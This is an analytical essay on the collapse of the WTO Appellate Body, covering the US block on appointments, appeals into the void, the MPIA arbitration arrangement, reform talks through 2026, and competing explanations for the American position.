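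Some examples are harder to defend. In 2008 the Appellate Body found no breach in the retaliation that the United States and Canada had imposed over a European ban on hormone-treated beef, but it still recommended that the parties start new proceedings. Nine other members joined the United States in criticizing this. In December 2019 the Appellate Body issued a report that commented on the DSB's procedure for adopting the ruling in a dispute between Morocco and Turkey, although Morocco had withdrawn its appeal and there were no issues left to address.

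USTR lists the Moroccan report among the cases in which the Appellate Body intruded on other WTO bodies. Another is a 2012 ruling on subsidies to Boeing, which explained how the DSB should start a procedure for gathering information. USTR's case is weaker here because the European Union had raised the question on appeal, and the United States had argued its own answer instead of objecting that the Appellate Body could not decide it.

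The Appellate Body defended Rule 15, which let its departing members finish their cases, as an efficient arrangement that other international tribunals also use. Without it, a new group of judges might have had to restart a half-finished appeal. USTR replies that governments put the equivalent rule into the International Court of Justice's statute, whereas the Appellate Body wrote Rule 15 itself.

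India had raised the same objection in February 1996, when it told the DSB that it understood the practical need for Rule 15 but that only the DSB could let someone serve beyond a fixed term. In 2017 the Appellate Body circulated a note stating that nobody had questioned the application of the rule "until recently". USTR calls this misleading because India had objected when the Appellate Body adopted the rule.

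The rule is easiest to defend for appeals that were nearly complete, but some former members served for more than a year after their terms ended. In 2008 the Appellate Body assigned one member to an appeal three days before that member's term expired. USTR also complains that former members kept drawing a monthly retainer and daily fees, which could reach about 300,000 Swiss francs a year, so they earned more when an appeal took longer. It offers no evidence that anyone delayed a case for money. The United States objected to the practice even when it won, as in a May 2018 ruling against European subsidies to Airbus that two former members had helped decide.

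A simple vote of approval by the DSB would have answered India's objection. The members could also have settled most of the other procedural points by agreement, and in 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted proposals for doing so.

### From one reading to a standing grievance

Disputed readings of a treaty became harder to correct. The zeroing dispute was at first about what the anti-dumping rules prohibited, but by 2008 the parties were also arguing about whether a panel could still consider that question.

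This left the United States with few ways to get the reading changed. It could ask the Appellate Body to reverse itself, but the Appellate Body had just said that it would need cogent reasons. It could seek an authoritative interpretation, but the governments that had won the zeroing cases could block one. Each new ruling also gave the next complainant more to cite. The United States said that errors became "locked in", and the Appellate Body member who wrote separately about "public body" in 2019 agreed.

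The United States contributed to this process by giving up zeroing only piecemeal. A government that stops a practice after one defeat rarely faces the same interpretation again, but here each new complaint gave the Appellate Body another occasion to repeat its interpretation.

But the subject matter also made repeat cases likely. The zeroing and public-body rulings applied to decisions that the Commerce Department makes routinely for many products and countries, and any of these decisions could lead to another case. The gambling ruling, by contrast, concerned a single entry in one schedule.

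## How the United States stopped appeals and what members did next

The United States could not get the disputed readings reversed, but it could stop the Appellate Body from hearing appeals. The DSB appoints Appellate Body members by consensus to four-year terms, and three of them must sit on each appeal. A government can therefore stop appeals by withholding consent to new appointments until fewer than three members remain.

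### From single seats to the whole tribunal

At first the United States objected to individual candidates. In 2011, as Hart and Murrill recount, the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. Officials reportedly had no other candidate in mind, but said reappointing Hillman did not fit their plans for the institution. In 2014 the administration opposed Kenya's nominee, James Gathii.

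In May 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, and this time gave its reasons in public. It told the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) that the Appellate Body's role was not to engage in "abstract discussions" that would not help resolve a dispute. All the living former members of the Appellate Body protested in a letter to the DSB's chair. They wrote that a government's disagreement with a ruling does not mean that the tribunal exceeded its mandate.

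The former members had reason to worry. Three members decide each appeal together, and any separate opinion is anonymous, so the United States was holding Chang responsible for joint rulings. Any other member who hoped for a second term now knew they could lose the job over an unwelcome opinion.

Still, the DSB later filled Chang's seat with American consent. The Trump administration went much further, refusing to let the selection process start for any vacancy, whoever the candidates were. According to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a review by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, Appellate Body members' terms began to run out in June 2017. By October 2018 only three members remained, and two of their terms ended on December 10, 2019. The Appellate Body lost its quorum the next day, and the last member's term ended in 2020. The Biden administration kept the block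 in place and linked any change to talks on reform.

### A duty to appoint

Most WTO members think the block breaks the rules. Article 17.2 of the DSU requires the DSB to appoint Appellate Body members and provides that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise". Colombia, which speaks for the governments that want to restart appointments, argues that the DSB must fill vacancies regardless of progress in reform talks.

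Colombia has a good argument from the text. The United States relies on the same word, "shall", when it complains that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline. The best reply is that the duty falls on the DSB as a whole, which can act only by consensus, and that a consensus rule must allow a member to object to a candidate. But that reply fits the US objections to Gathii and Chang better than it fits the US refusal since 2017 to consider anyone. The United States does not rely on that reply much. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it objected that new appointments would "restore the conditions that produced those problems in the first place".

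Article 17.2 is also practically unenforceable. If another government brought a case against the United States for breaching it and the panel agreed, the United States could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal because the United States has blocked appointments.

One proposed way around the veto was to appoint Appellate Body members by vote. Article IX:1 of the Marrakesh Agreement lets the General Council decide by a majority of votes cast when it cannot reach consensus. However, a footnote to that article requires consensus when the General Council meets as the DSB, and the DSU gives the DSB the power to appoint. A vote would have worked only if WTO members had accepted that the General Council could make the appointments in the DSB's place.

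Voting came up again in December 2019, when the General Council was due to consider a reform text. Charnovitz (2019), in *The Attack on the Appellate Body*, suspected that the text's supporters had framed it as a General Council decision so that they could pass it without the United States. Charnovitz, a trade lawyer, thought the American complaints were "bogus" but still opposed passing the text this way. Members had never used their power to vote, and Charnovitz thought that using it for the first time on a matter reserved for consensus would disregard the rule of law.

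Members never held a vote, partly because of the legal doubt and probably also because each values its own veto. Outvoting the United States might not have achieved much anyway, since it could have refused to recognize the new judges or their rulings.

### The Walker proposals

David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, spent 2019 looking for terms on which the United States would lift the block. Governments submitted twelve proposals. In October, his *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (Walker, 2019) presented the reform text, a draft decision that addressed most of the American procedural complaints.

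| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Vacancies | The DSB must fill them, and selection starts automatically 180 days before a term ends |
| Expired terms | A member may take new appeals until 60 days before the term ends, and may finish an appeal afterwards only if the hearing has already taken place |
| Deadline | 90 days, unless the parties agree with the Appellate Body on an extension |
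| National law | Its meaning is a question of fact, which parties cannot appeal |
| Advisory opinions | No ruling on issues that neither party raised, and rulings on other issues only as far as the dispute requires |
| Precedent | Rulings do not create it, but tribunals should take earlier reports into account where relevant |
| Overreach | Rulings cannot add to or diminish rights and obligations, and tribunals must follow Article 17.6(ii) in anti-dumping cases |
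| Dialogue | Members and the Appellate Body meet informally at least once a year |

Walker acknowledged that adopting this text would mean agreeing that the Appellate Body had "in some respects, not been functioning as intended". That was a large concession from governments that had won most of their cases against the United States. The draft gave Washington most of what it had asked for on national law and expired terms.

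The parts about overreach offered less, because they repeat Articles 3.2 and 19.2 of the DSU, which the Appellate Body had always said it was obeying, without supplying the test those articles lack. South Centre's *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) counts the reference to Article 17.6(ii) among the concessions, since the United States had obtained that provision to protect zeroing. But the Appellate Body had claimed to follow that provision too.

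According to the Third World Network, the United States rejected the draft on October 15, the day Walker presented it. In December a large majority of members supported the draft in the General Council, but the United States rejected it again. It said there had been no discussion of "why the Appellate Body has deviated from the rules" or how to make sure it would follow them in future.

The second part of this objection has some force. The Appellate Body had missed the DSU's deadline for years, and Walker's draft repeated the deadline without adding a penalty. But the United States did not propose a penalty either, and it is hard to see how members could have answered its question about causes to its satisfaction. The South Centre concluded that the United States wanted to hold the Appellate Body "hostage" to increase its own leverage. The draft would have reduced that leverage by starting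 selection automatically, although the final appointment would still have needed consensus.

### An appeal with nobody to hear it

Members can still appeal even though the Appellate Body has lost its quorum, so a losing government can keep a panel report from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void".

The United States did this in February 2026, in a dispute with China over clean energy (DS623). The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law, gives energy projects extra tax credits if they use enough American steel, iron and manufactured parts. According to ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, investors across the American renewables industry had built these "domestic content" bonuses into their financial models. China complained in March 2024 that the bonuses discriminated against imports.

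The panel agreed on January 30, 2026. It found that the credits broke the GATT's national treatment rule, which requires equal treatment for imported goods, and the WTO's agreements on investment measures and subsidies (Zhou, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, 2026). The United States had defended the credits under the public morals exception, which it had also invoked in the gambling case, but the panel rejected the defense. It recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by October 1, 2026 (Reuters, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*, 2026).

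The United States appealed on February 24, which halted the dispute. The October deadline never became binding, and China cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. It could eventually have gotten that permission if a working Appellate Body had upheld the ruling.

At the same meeting, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). The US representative accused the panel of "flawed legal shortcuts" and of ignoring China's dominance in renewable energy.

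In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (EEAS, 2026), the European Union said that an appeal was a right, but that using it now amounted to blocking the dispute. It also thought the case showed why panels need an appeal tribunal to check them, since any reading of the GATT's exceptions matters to every member. On that view, the United States may have had a legitimate ground for appeal but couldn't get a hearing because it had itself stopped appeals.

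### Who uses the void

METI counted 26 appeals into the void between December 2019 and the end of March 2025. The EU filed another in November 2025, and the American appeal in DS623 brings the total to at least 28. Governments later settled or ended two of the first 26 disputes. Another seven disputes were already on appeal when the Appellate Body stopped functioning and were still unresolved in March 2025.

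The United States has filed about a third of these appeals, more than any other member. In January 2023 it appealed several rulings against its steel and aluminum tariffs, which it had defended on national-security grounds. India, China, Indonesia, Morocco and others have also filed such appeals, and most of the governments that have done so want the Appellate Body restored.

Even the EU, which helped set up an alternative to the Appellate Body, has appealed into the void. In October 2025 a panel ruled against its duties on Indonesian stainless steel. The EU appealed on November 21, and Indonesia filed its own appeal six days later. The EU said that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration, and that Indonesia had earlier blocked a ruling on its raw-material exports in the same way. Indonesia disputed that the EU had offered arbitration. The EU also said it would not expect later panels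 to rely on the stainless steel ruling.

This reciprocity is probably the most damaging effect of the block. A government that would accept a binding ruling if others did has little reason to accept one when its opponent can avoid it. Some governments have therefore tried to discourage such avoidance. In February 2021 the EU changed its law so that it can retaliate against a country that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration. Brazil adopted a similar rule in 2022 that lets it retaliate 60 days after giving notice. These laws may deter some appeals, but they let the complaining government retaliate without the WTO's permission, which the DSU was supposed to prevent.

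Members also bring fewer cases than before. METI's figures compare the last five years of the Appellate Body with the five years after it:

| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for consultations | 105 | 38 |
| Disputes that reached a panel | 77 | 27 |
| Disputes with an adopted panel report | 44 | 13 |
| Disputes settled, withdrawn or lapsed | 11 | 20 |

The loss of appeals cannot explain the whole decline. The earlier period includes 2018, when a wave of new tariffs led to a near-record 39 disputes, and the later one includes the pandemic. Disputes also recovered slightly in 2025, when members started 13, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

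The thirteen adopted reports show that some losing governments still accept rulings they could have blocked. Others ask for more time. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked the DSB to postpone a decision on a July 2026 ruling about Turkish electric vehicle measures while they seek a settlement.

Howse argues in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, a 2023 essay, that the damage is easy to exaggerate. He found that panels kept following the Appellate Body's case law after the Appellate Body stopped working, and that the parties rarely asked them to reconsider it. If that is right, the United States closed the tribunal without getting rid of most of the interpretations it disliked. But it no longer has to obey a panel that applies them.

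### Arbitration in place of appeals

In April 2020 the EU and other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the DSU, which lets two governments agree to settle a dispute by arbitration. MPIA participants promise to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators while the Appellate Body cannot hear them. This promise is political, so the parties also sign an arbitration agreement in each case.

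Three arbitrators, normally from a pool of ten, then review the panel's legal findings and aim to finish within 90 days. Their award does not need to be adopted by the DSB, so the loser cannot block it. The winner can still ask for permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply.

The MPIA had 27 participants in March 2025. A year later, Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) listed 34, or 61 WTO members if the EU's 27 countries are counted separately. The list includes China, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and, more recently, the United Kingdom, Malaysia and Viet Nam. It does not include the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Türkiye. In February 2026, when the MPIA had slightly fewer participants, the EU said they accounted for close to 60 percent of world trade.

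The MPIA arbitrators have heard few cases. Their first award, the 2022 ruling on frozen fries, took only 76 days. Howse thinks they did better than the Appellate Body because they gave effect to the rule on permissible interpretations. That is awkward for the United States, which stayed out of the one forum that had started to accept its argument. A second award followed in July 2025, in an EU complaint about Chinese court orders that kept patent owners from suing abroad. Türkiye is outside the MPIA, but it and the EU used nearly the same procedure in a 2022 dispute over medicines.

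The number of awards may understate the arrangement's effect, because an agreement to arbitrate also stops the loser from blocking a panel report by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. METI found that by March 2025 governments had agreed to this kind of arbitration in thirteen cases. They settled or ended five, and in four others the DSB adopted the panel report without an appeal.

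One of these was Japan's complaint about Chinese duties on stainless steel. Japan joined the MPIA in March 2023, while the case was under way, and signed an arbitration agreement with China in April. The panel ruled against China in June, and China accepted the report in July. A year later, China removed its duties on Japanese steel but kept those on steel from the EU, Indonesia and South Korea. METI credits much of this result to the arbitration agreement. China's different treatment of the other exporters is weaker evidence for that than it looks, since Japan was the one that had won the case. But without the agreement, China could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals.

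The MPIA works reasonably well among its participants, but China cannot use it in the dispute over American tax credits because the United States has not joined.

### Reform talks since 2022

In April 2022, the United States opened informal discussions in which governments listed more than 230 interests they wanted a reform to serve. At their conference in Geneva that June, trade ministers, including the American one, promised talks aimed at having a "fully and well-functioning dispute settlement system" by 2024. In July 2023, the United States circulated its own paper, which contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026).

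Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the talks from February 2023 and produced a draft of more than 40 pages a year later. The draft would have required tribunals to decide only what was necessary to resolve a dispute, stated that past rulings were not precedent, and given members a procedure for discussing legal interpretations. The section on appeals contained only the words "Work in Progress". A week later Guatemala reportedly dismissed Molina as its deputy ambassador, and that round of talks ended.

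Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, took over in the spring of 2024, and members spent about 170 more hours in discussion. They came closer to agreeing on some limits to appeals. Under the provisional texts, a party could appeal only on points that affected what the losing government had to change, and could challenge a panel's factual findings only for egregious errors that it had already raised with the panel. Appeals would normally last no more than 90 days.

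But members could not agree whether there should be a standing tribunal, or whether a losing party should have an automatic right to appeal. Most preferred to keep the main features of the old system. Members missed the deadline at the end of 2024, and in December 2025 the DSB's chair reported that many did not want to resume talks until the time was right.

The WTO's next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé from March 26 to 30, 2026, produced no meaningful outcome on reform. The wider reform talks that followed cover decision-making, development, fair competition and the WTO's basic principles, and leave dispute settlement to a separate process. In that process, members have so far agreed only to hold information sessions. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting* (2026) records that the EU accepted these sessions in July on condition that they remained "purely informational".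 By September, members had decided they needed to relearn the system's history.

The agenda of the October 27 session included the idea of making panel reports final. The DSB could then adopt every report by reverse consensus again, and a losing party could no longer block a report by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. This would be simple, and it might suit small countries that cannot afford two rounds of litigation. It would also remove the protection against error that governments wanted when they gave up their veto in 1995. The United States may like this option no better than the old system, because it would have to accept binding rulings, with no appeal, from panels it has called wrong.

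The American position has also hardened. In April 2026 the United States told the DSB that members would have to consider "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system" before further talks could be productive. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that in October the United States objected to the DSB chair summarizing members' views.

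On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that members start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused again. It referred to a list of 56 alleged breaches by the Appellate Body that it had presented in October, and said it could not accept the Appellate Body operating fully while members were still discussing reform.

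### Disabling enforcement without leaving

The United States defected by disabling the WTO's enforcement system without withdrawing from the treaties, and it still takes part in that system.

At the April 2026 meeting of the DSB, for example, the United States reported on its compliance with several old rulings, including one on Japanese steel for which it has filed 269 addenda to its status report. It pressed the EU to approve genetically modified crops faster under a ruling against the EU, and it joined a consensus that gave India and Taiwan more time to settle a dispute over tariffs. It also takes part in other countries' cases as a third party.

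By staying in the WTO, the United States keeps its treaty rights and a veto over most WTO decisions. But disabling appeals hurts the United States too, because other governments can block the rulings it wins, as Canada did with the 2019 ruling on zeroing.

At the November meeting, Brazil also asked for a panel in a new complaint against the United States, over two additional duties of 25 and 12.5 percent that covered most of Brazil's exports. The United States blocked this first request, but it cannot block a second one on its own. If the panel rules for Brazil, though, the United States can appeal into the void.

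## Did the rulings cause the breakdown?

The official American explanation for the block has hardly changed since 2017. In July 2025 the United States told the DSB that WTO tribunals adopt interpretations that depart from the agreed text and then treat them as precedent. It said limits on the tribunals were vital to keep the country from being subject to rules that Congress had not approved. There are at least four other explanations, and each implies different evidence.

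| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Expansive interpretation | The United States objects to weakly supported readings whoever gains from them, and other governments that lose through such readings react in a similar way |
| Lost freedom to use trade remedies | Objections follow American losses, especially in cases that matter to steel and similar industries, however sound the ruling |
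| China's rise | Objections grow after China joined in 2001 and focus on rulings that help Chinese exporters |
| Failure to update the rules by negotiation | Grievances build up among all frequent losers, because nobody can get a reading changed |
| A turn to unilateral tariffs | The block starts when Washington wants tariffs that the rules forbid, and no reform ends it |

The first two are hard to separate because the Appellate Body restricted trade remedies by interpreting treaties. The most useful evidence comes from rulings where they have different implications.

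### Complaints before 2017

Some Americans opposed the system before the Appellate Body had interpreted anything. *Why Trump Shot the Sheriffs* (Bown and Keynes, 2020) recounts that in 1995 Robert Lighthizer, then an adviser to Senator Robert Dole, pushed for a law that would let the United States leave the WTO after three adverse rulings. Alan Wolff, who like Lighthizer represented the steel industry in trade-remedy cases, testified for the bill, but Congress rejected it.

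Criticism spread as the United States lost more cases. Hart and Murrill note that in the Trade Act of 2002, Congress told American negotiators to seek changes that would make WTO tribunals defer to the fact-finding and technical expertise of US agencies. In 2003 John Greenwald, a trade negotiator whom the Obama administration later nominated to the Appellate Body, called WTO dispute settlement "far more an exercise in policy-making" than even-handed interpretation.

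That same year the Bush administration proposed Lighthizer for the Appellate Body. WTO members preferred another American candidate, the law professor Merit Janow, and the administration ended her service after one term. Jennifer Hillman, whom the Obama administration dropped in 2011, later recalled press reports that Washington wanted someone more willing to dissent in trade-remedy cases. Michael Froman, the US Trade Representative in 2016, said the refusal to reappoint Seung Wha Chang was about whether Appellate Body members were keeping to the negotiated agreement or "creating new law".

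The Trump administration therefore did not invent the grievance, and the Biden administration kept blocking appointments. But the official explanation, that the United States was responding to the rulings, does not explain why it began blocking every appointment in 2017. The Appellate Body had issued most of the rulings on zeroing and state companies that USTR complains about by 2011. For the next six years the United States protested, complied with many of the rulings against it, and contested individual seats.

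The obvious change that year was that Lighthizer became US Trade Representative. In 2017 he praised the GATT, under which "you would bring panels and then you would have a negotiation". He was objecting to binding rulings in general, so a more cautious Appellate Body would not have satisfied him.

### Weak readings or lost cases

The United States mostly did not object to expansive rulings that favored it, which suggests that it did not object to expansive interpretation as such. It welcomed the 1998 ruling on outside briefs and benefited from the 2004 ruling on foreign price benchmarks, though neither ruling had a firm basis in the text.

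The United States also attacked at least one ruling with good support in the treaty text, the one that enforced the "unforeseen developments" condition for safeguards. Peter Van den Bossche, a former Appellate Body member, told Bown and Keynes that most of the cases in which the United States alleges overreach are trade-remedy cases.

Some evidence suggests that the United States cared about more than results. It also protested about missed deadlines and expired terms in cases it had won. It risked little by protesting, because it kept its victories. Still, a government interested only in results had no need to protest in those cases, unless it wanted a record to cite later.

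Zeroing also gives the official explanation some support. The United States gave up zeroing first in average-to-average comparisons, where the text was clearest, and held out longer in annual reviews, where the Appellate Body's reading was more doubtful. But annual reviews determine the duty that importers finally pay, so the government also had more to lose there.

The United States probably attacked particular Appellate Body interpretations because it had lost cases over them. Some of those rulings were weakly reasoned, which made the attack easier to sustain under presidents of both parties.

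Bown and Keynes also discuss a cultural explanation, that Europeans are comfortable with courts that create law by inferring what a treaty doesn't state, while Americans treat a treaty like a contract. This fits the American record poorly, because the United States asked the Appellate Body to let the meaning of China's commitment on recorded music change over time, which a strict reader of contracts would be unlikely to do.

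### What the rulings cost American industry

Trade remedies have unusual political importance in the United States. Since 1934 Congress has let presidents negotiate tariff cuts, but one condition was that the country keep the right to impose anti-dumping duties. Bown and Keynes found that trade remedies were the subject of nearly two-thirds of the 141 disputes that other members brought against the United States between 1995 and January 2017, but barely a third of disputes between other countries.

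*Trump Ended WTO Dispute Settlement. Trade Remedies are Needed to Fix it* (Bown, 2022) gives combined totals of anti-dumping duties, anti-subsidy duties and safeguards from 1995 to 2019, which allow a comparison with other heavy users.

| Member | Final measures | Disputed at the WTO | Disputed per 100 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 632 | 143 | 23 |
| India | 728 | 40 | 5 |
| European Union | 344 | 18 | 5 |
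| Brazil | 269 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| China | 245 | 11 | 4 |

India imposed more of these measures than the United States but faced far fewer challenges. Zeroing accounts for part of the gap, because one complaint about it can cover many measures. A European complaint in 2003 covered 21 American anti-dumping cases, and a Japanese one in 2004 covered 16. Bown and Keynes add that these complaints were comparatively easy to bring because the US government itself supplied the evidence.

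The rulings seem to have had a modest economic effect. The share of US imports subject to trade remedies fell from 5.5 percent in 1999 to 1.9 percent in 2013, but Bown and Keynes doubt that WTO rulings reduced the share by more than two or three percentage points. Another possible cause they mention is that American companies with foreign suppliers had become less keen on protection.

But the losses fell on a few very influential industries, mostly steel and some chemicals, and the Trump administration had put a former steel lawyer in charge of trade policy. This explains the content of the American objections better than any rival explanation does. It explains the timing of the block less well, because the share of imports covered by trade remedies had already been rising for several years by then.

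### Loss rates and the list of 56

USTR supports its case by noting that other members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, and that the United States lost up to about 90 percent of the ones they pursued. The number of disputes is unusually high. *WTO Dispute Settlement and the Appellate Body* (Fiorini, Hoekman and colleagues, 2020) counts only 85 against the European Union by October 2019.

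The United States' loss rate as a respondent is ordinary. Simon Lester, a legal scholar whom Bown and Keynes cite, estimates that panels found at least one violation in roughly 90 percent of all disputes. If the American rate is also about 90 percent, the average for other respondents must be about the same.

Respondents lose so often because complainants choose the cases. Suppose a government suspects that 100 foreign measures break the rules but has strong evidence against only 20. Litigation takes years and the complainant generally has to prove its case, so the government challenges only those 20 and wins 18. Respondents have then lost 90 percent of the disputes, although the government showed a breach in only 18 of the 100 measures. Settlements lower the rate somewhat, since a respondent can withdraw a measure it has no hope of defending.

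The definition of a loss pushes the rate up further. A dispute can contain dozens of claims, and a single violation counts as a loss. If a complaint has ten independent claims, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Real claims overlap, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a respondent can defeat most of the claims and still be recorded as the loser.

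USTR also says that the WTO has found an American measure unlawful "between five and six times per year, every year" for 25 years, which looks too high unless USTR is counting several measures per dispute. That rate implies 125 to 150 findings, and applying the 90 percent rate to all 155 disputes gives a number in that range. But governments settle or drop many complaints before a panel reports. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of disputes with an adopted panel report was less than half the number of new complaints.

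None of this shows that the rulings were right. If a tribunal favored complainants, governments would start bringing weaker cases, and respondents might lose about as often as before, so loss rates are poor evidence for either side.

According to the WTO, the United States used the DSB's October 2026 meeting to identify 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in support of its charge that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and called the breaches systemic.

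That is fewer than three examples a year. The Appellate Body had decided 101 appeals by its 2011 ruling on Chinese tires, and it decided dozens more before it closed. Even if every example comes from a different ruling, the list covers fewer than half of the Appellate Body's rulings. That would still be a lot of rulings for one government to regard as unlawful. But the number measures American objections, and some of those USTR published in 2020 are much stronger than others.

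The list begins in 2000, so it leaves out the 1998 turtle ruling, which the United States praised but Thailand and India condemned as adding to their obligations.

### China's rise

The main target of US trade remedies shifted from Japan and South Korea to China. In 1997 Japan and South Korea accounted for about 60 percent of the US imports under trade remedies, and China for less than 2 percent. Twenty years later China accounted for more than half. When the Appellate Body narrowed the definition of a public body in 2011, it restricted a tool that the United States was increasingly using against Chinese goods.

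The timing fits fairly well. In December 2016 China brought complaints against the United States and the European Union, arguing that they could no longer treat it as a non-market economy. A Chinese victory would have made it harder to impose high anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. The United States began blocking all appointments to the Appellate Body in 2017. Neither complaint succeeded in the end.

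American officials also felt they were policing China alone. Bown and Keynes count 18 US complaints against China over practices that harmed many countries, such as subsidies and weak protection of intellectual property. Other members joined only seven. Froman complained that other governments were happy to let the United States take on China but put in little effort themselves. He also said American companies often refused to supply evidence because they feared retaliation. These frustrations were real, but the Appellate Body did not cause them.

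Worry about China cannot explain the whole dispute, because the United States fought over zeroing mainly with Canada, the European Union, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. Like the United States, the European Union and Japan worried about China and criticized the public-body ruling, but neither blocked appointments.

### Negotiations that failed

Bown and Keynes blame part of the collapse on the WTO's lack of a working legislature. Negotiators could not fill gaps in the rules or correct the tribunal's mistakes. The Appellate Body had to settle ambiguities that governments had deliberately left in the treaties, and it had to do so without issuing rulings that any government would find politically unacceptable. Bown and Keynes think it may be impressive that the system lasted as long as it did.

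USTR argues the reverse, that members stopped negotiating because they could get what they wanted from the Appellate Body. Lighthizer told trade ministers in December 2017 that governments seemed to think they could win concessions through lawsuits "that they could never get at the negotiating table". After losing a zeroing case to the European Union in 2006, the United States quoted a supporter of the ruling who had praised the Appellate Body for making a contribution to free trade that "could not be made by negotiation alone".

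USTR's argument has merit on zeroing, because governments that had won a ban through litigation had no reason to make concessions to get one in negotiations, or to trade it away. The argument is much weaker as a general explanation of why WTO talks failed. The Doha Round also stalled over tariff cuts on farm and industrial goods, which no WTO tribunal could have ordered. USTR's claim that members have agreed to no substantive new rules since the WTO began also overlooks the amendment on medicines.

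The failure of negotiations helps explain why the American grievance grew for so long. If members had been able to agree on new rules, the United States might have regained the right to use zeroing by conceding something else. But the failure affected every member, so it does not explain why only the United States blocked appointments.

### The turn to unilateral tariffs

The WTO was partly a bargain to restrain the United States. In the 1980s the United States used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to investigate other countries' trade practices and threaten those countries with tariffs, acting, in Bown and Keynes's words, as "prosecutor, judge, and jury". Other governments accepted binding rulings in 1995 partly because they expected the rulings to replace such threats. The United States now uses Section 301 again, including for the duties that Brazil challenged in November 2026.

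The block began in 2017, before the large tariffs on steel, aluminum and Chinese goods in 2018. Bown and Keynes think the administration had probably settled its WTO strategy before it began its broader tariff campaign. A government that wants to impose tariffs at will has a reason to disable the tribunal that could rule against them, so the administration may have planned the block and the tariffs together. But the earlier complaints about trade remedies are enough to explain why the block began.

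The tariff explanation is stronger for the period after 2019. By then the United States had measures that it expected to lose disputes over, and it later appealed into the void to protect its steel and aluminum tariffs. A functioning Appellate Body would have harmed US interests more than before, which may be one reason the US position on reform has hardened.

Interpretation might also have contributed to the "national security" tariffs of 2018. Bown mentions, as one possibility among several, that the WTO restricted ordinary trade remedies so tightly that industries demanded cruder protection, such as these tariffs. That explanation fits poorly with his finding that the share of imports under trade remedies in the G20, a group of large economies, was higher in 2019 than at any time since the WTO began.

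### What other governments and insiders thought

The European Union's experience suggests that expansive interpretation was not enough to cause the breakdown. The European Union lost on zeroing before the United States did, and gave up the practice. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) still calls a fully functioning dispute system "a key priority". The comparison is imperfect, since members disputed only 18 European trade-remedy measures and 143 American ones. The European Union therefore had less to resent, and it also had a lot to gain as a frequent complainant.

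Fiorini and colleagues ran an anonymous 35-question online survey from mid-June to mid-September 2019 to find out how widely others shared the American view. They sent it to every WTO delegation and to trade lawyers and business groups, and received 168 responses, about a third of them from government officials.

Overall, 42 percent of respondents said the Appellate Body had gone beyond its mandate. The figure was 50 percent among Geneva-based officials who worked on disputes and 60 percent among lawyers in private firms. Only 44 percent of all respondents thought the Appellate Body had always acted consistently with the DSU. Yet almost all respondents agreed that the trading system needs binding rulings and automatic adoption.

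The percentages are less precise than they look. Officials from only 25 of 136 members responded, counting the European Union as one, and none came from the American or Chinese government. Only 15 respondents worked for law firms, so 60 percent of that group is about nine people. Another 78 people opened the survey and answered nothing. The United States had been publicly attacking the Appellate Body for two years by then, which may have influenced some answers.

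Even so, the survey is decent evidence that the charge of overreach was more than an American excuse. It is also evidence against the idea that belief in overreach leads governments to shut a tribunal down. By October 2019, 88 members had formally proposed filling the vacant seats, again counting the European Union as one, and none supported the block. Many of the rest may not have cared, since Fiorini and colleagues found that 82 members never spoke about appointments in the DSB between January 2017 and September 2019.

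### The best case for each side

USTR's most ambitious argument, a democratic one, is that three people in Geneva have no legitimate authority to impose a rule on the United States that neither the government nor Congress accepted. This goes too far, because Congress approved the agreement that set up the tribunal. The government can also choose not to comply with a ruling. In the dispute over its cotton subsidies, for example, the United States paid Brazil $147 million a year for several years instead of complying. Bown and Keynes count fewer than 20 cases that ended with the WTO authorizing retaliation.

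Stephen Vaughn, USTR's general counsel under Trump, makes a better argument. He says the American negotiators wrote good limits into the treaties, including the 90-day deadline, the ban on adding obligations and the instruction to accept permissible readings of the anti-dumping rules. But he says none of these limits helped the United States much in practice. If he is right, it was reasonable to reject the Walker text, which largely restated those limits.

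In November 2018 the European Union, China, Canada, India and others had proposed giving the Appellate Body more members and longer terms so that it could meet its deadlines. Vaughn was scathing about this earlier offer too, because he thought it would give more power to an unelected body that the United States had complained was already too powerful.

The Trump administration put forward no proposals of its own, which weakens this position by making it harder to believe that the administration wanted better limits.

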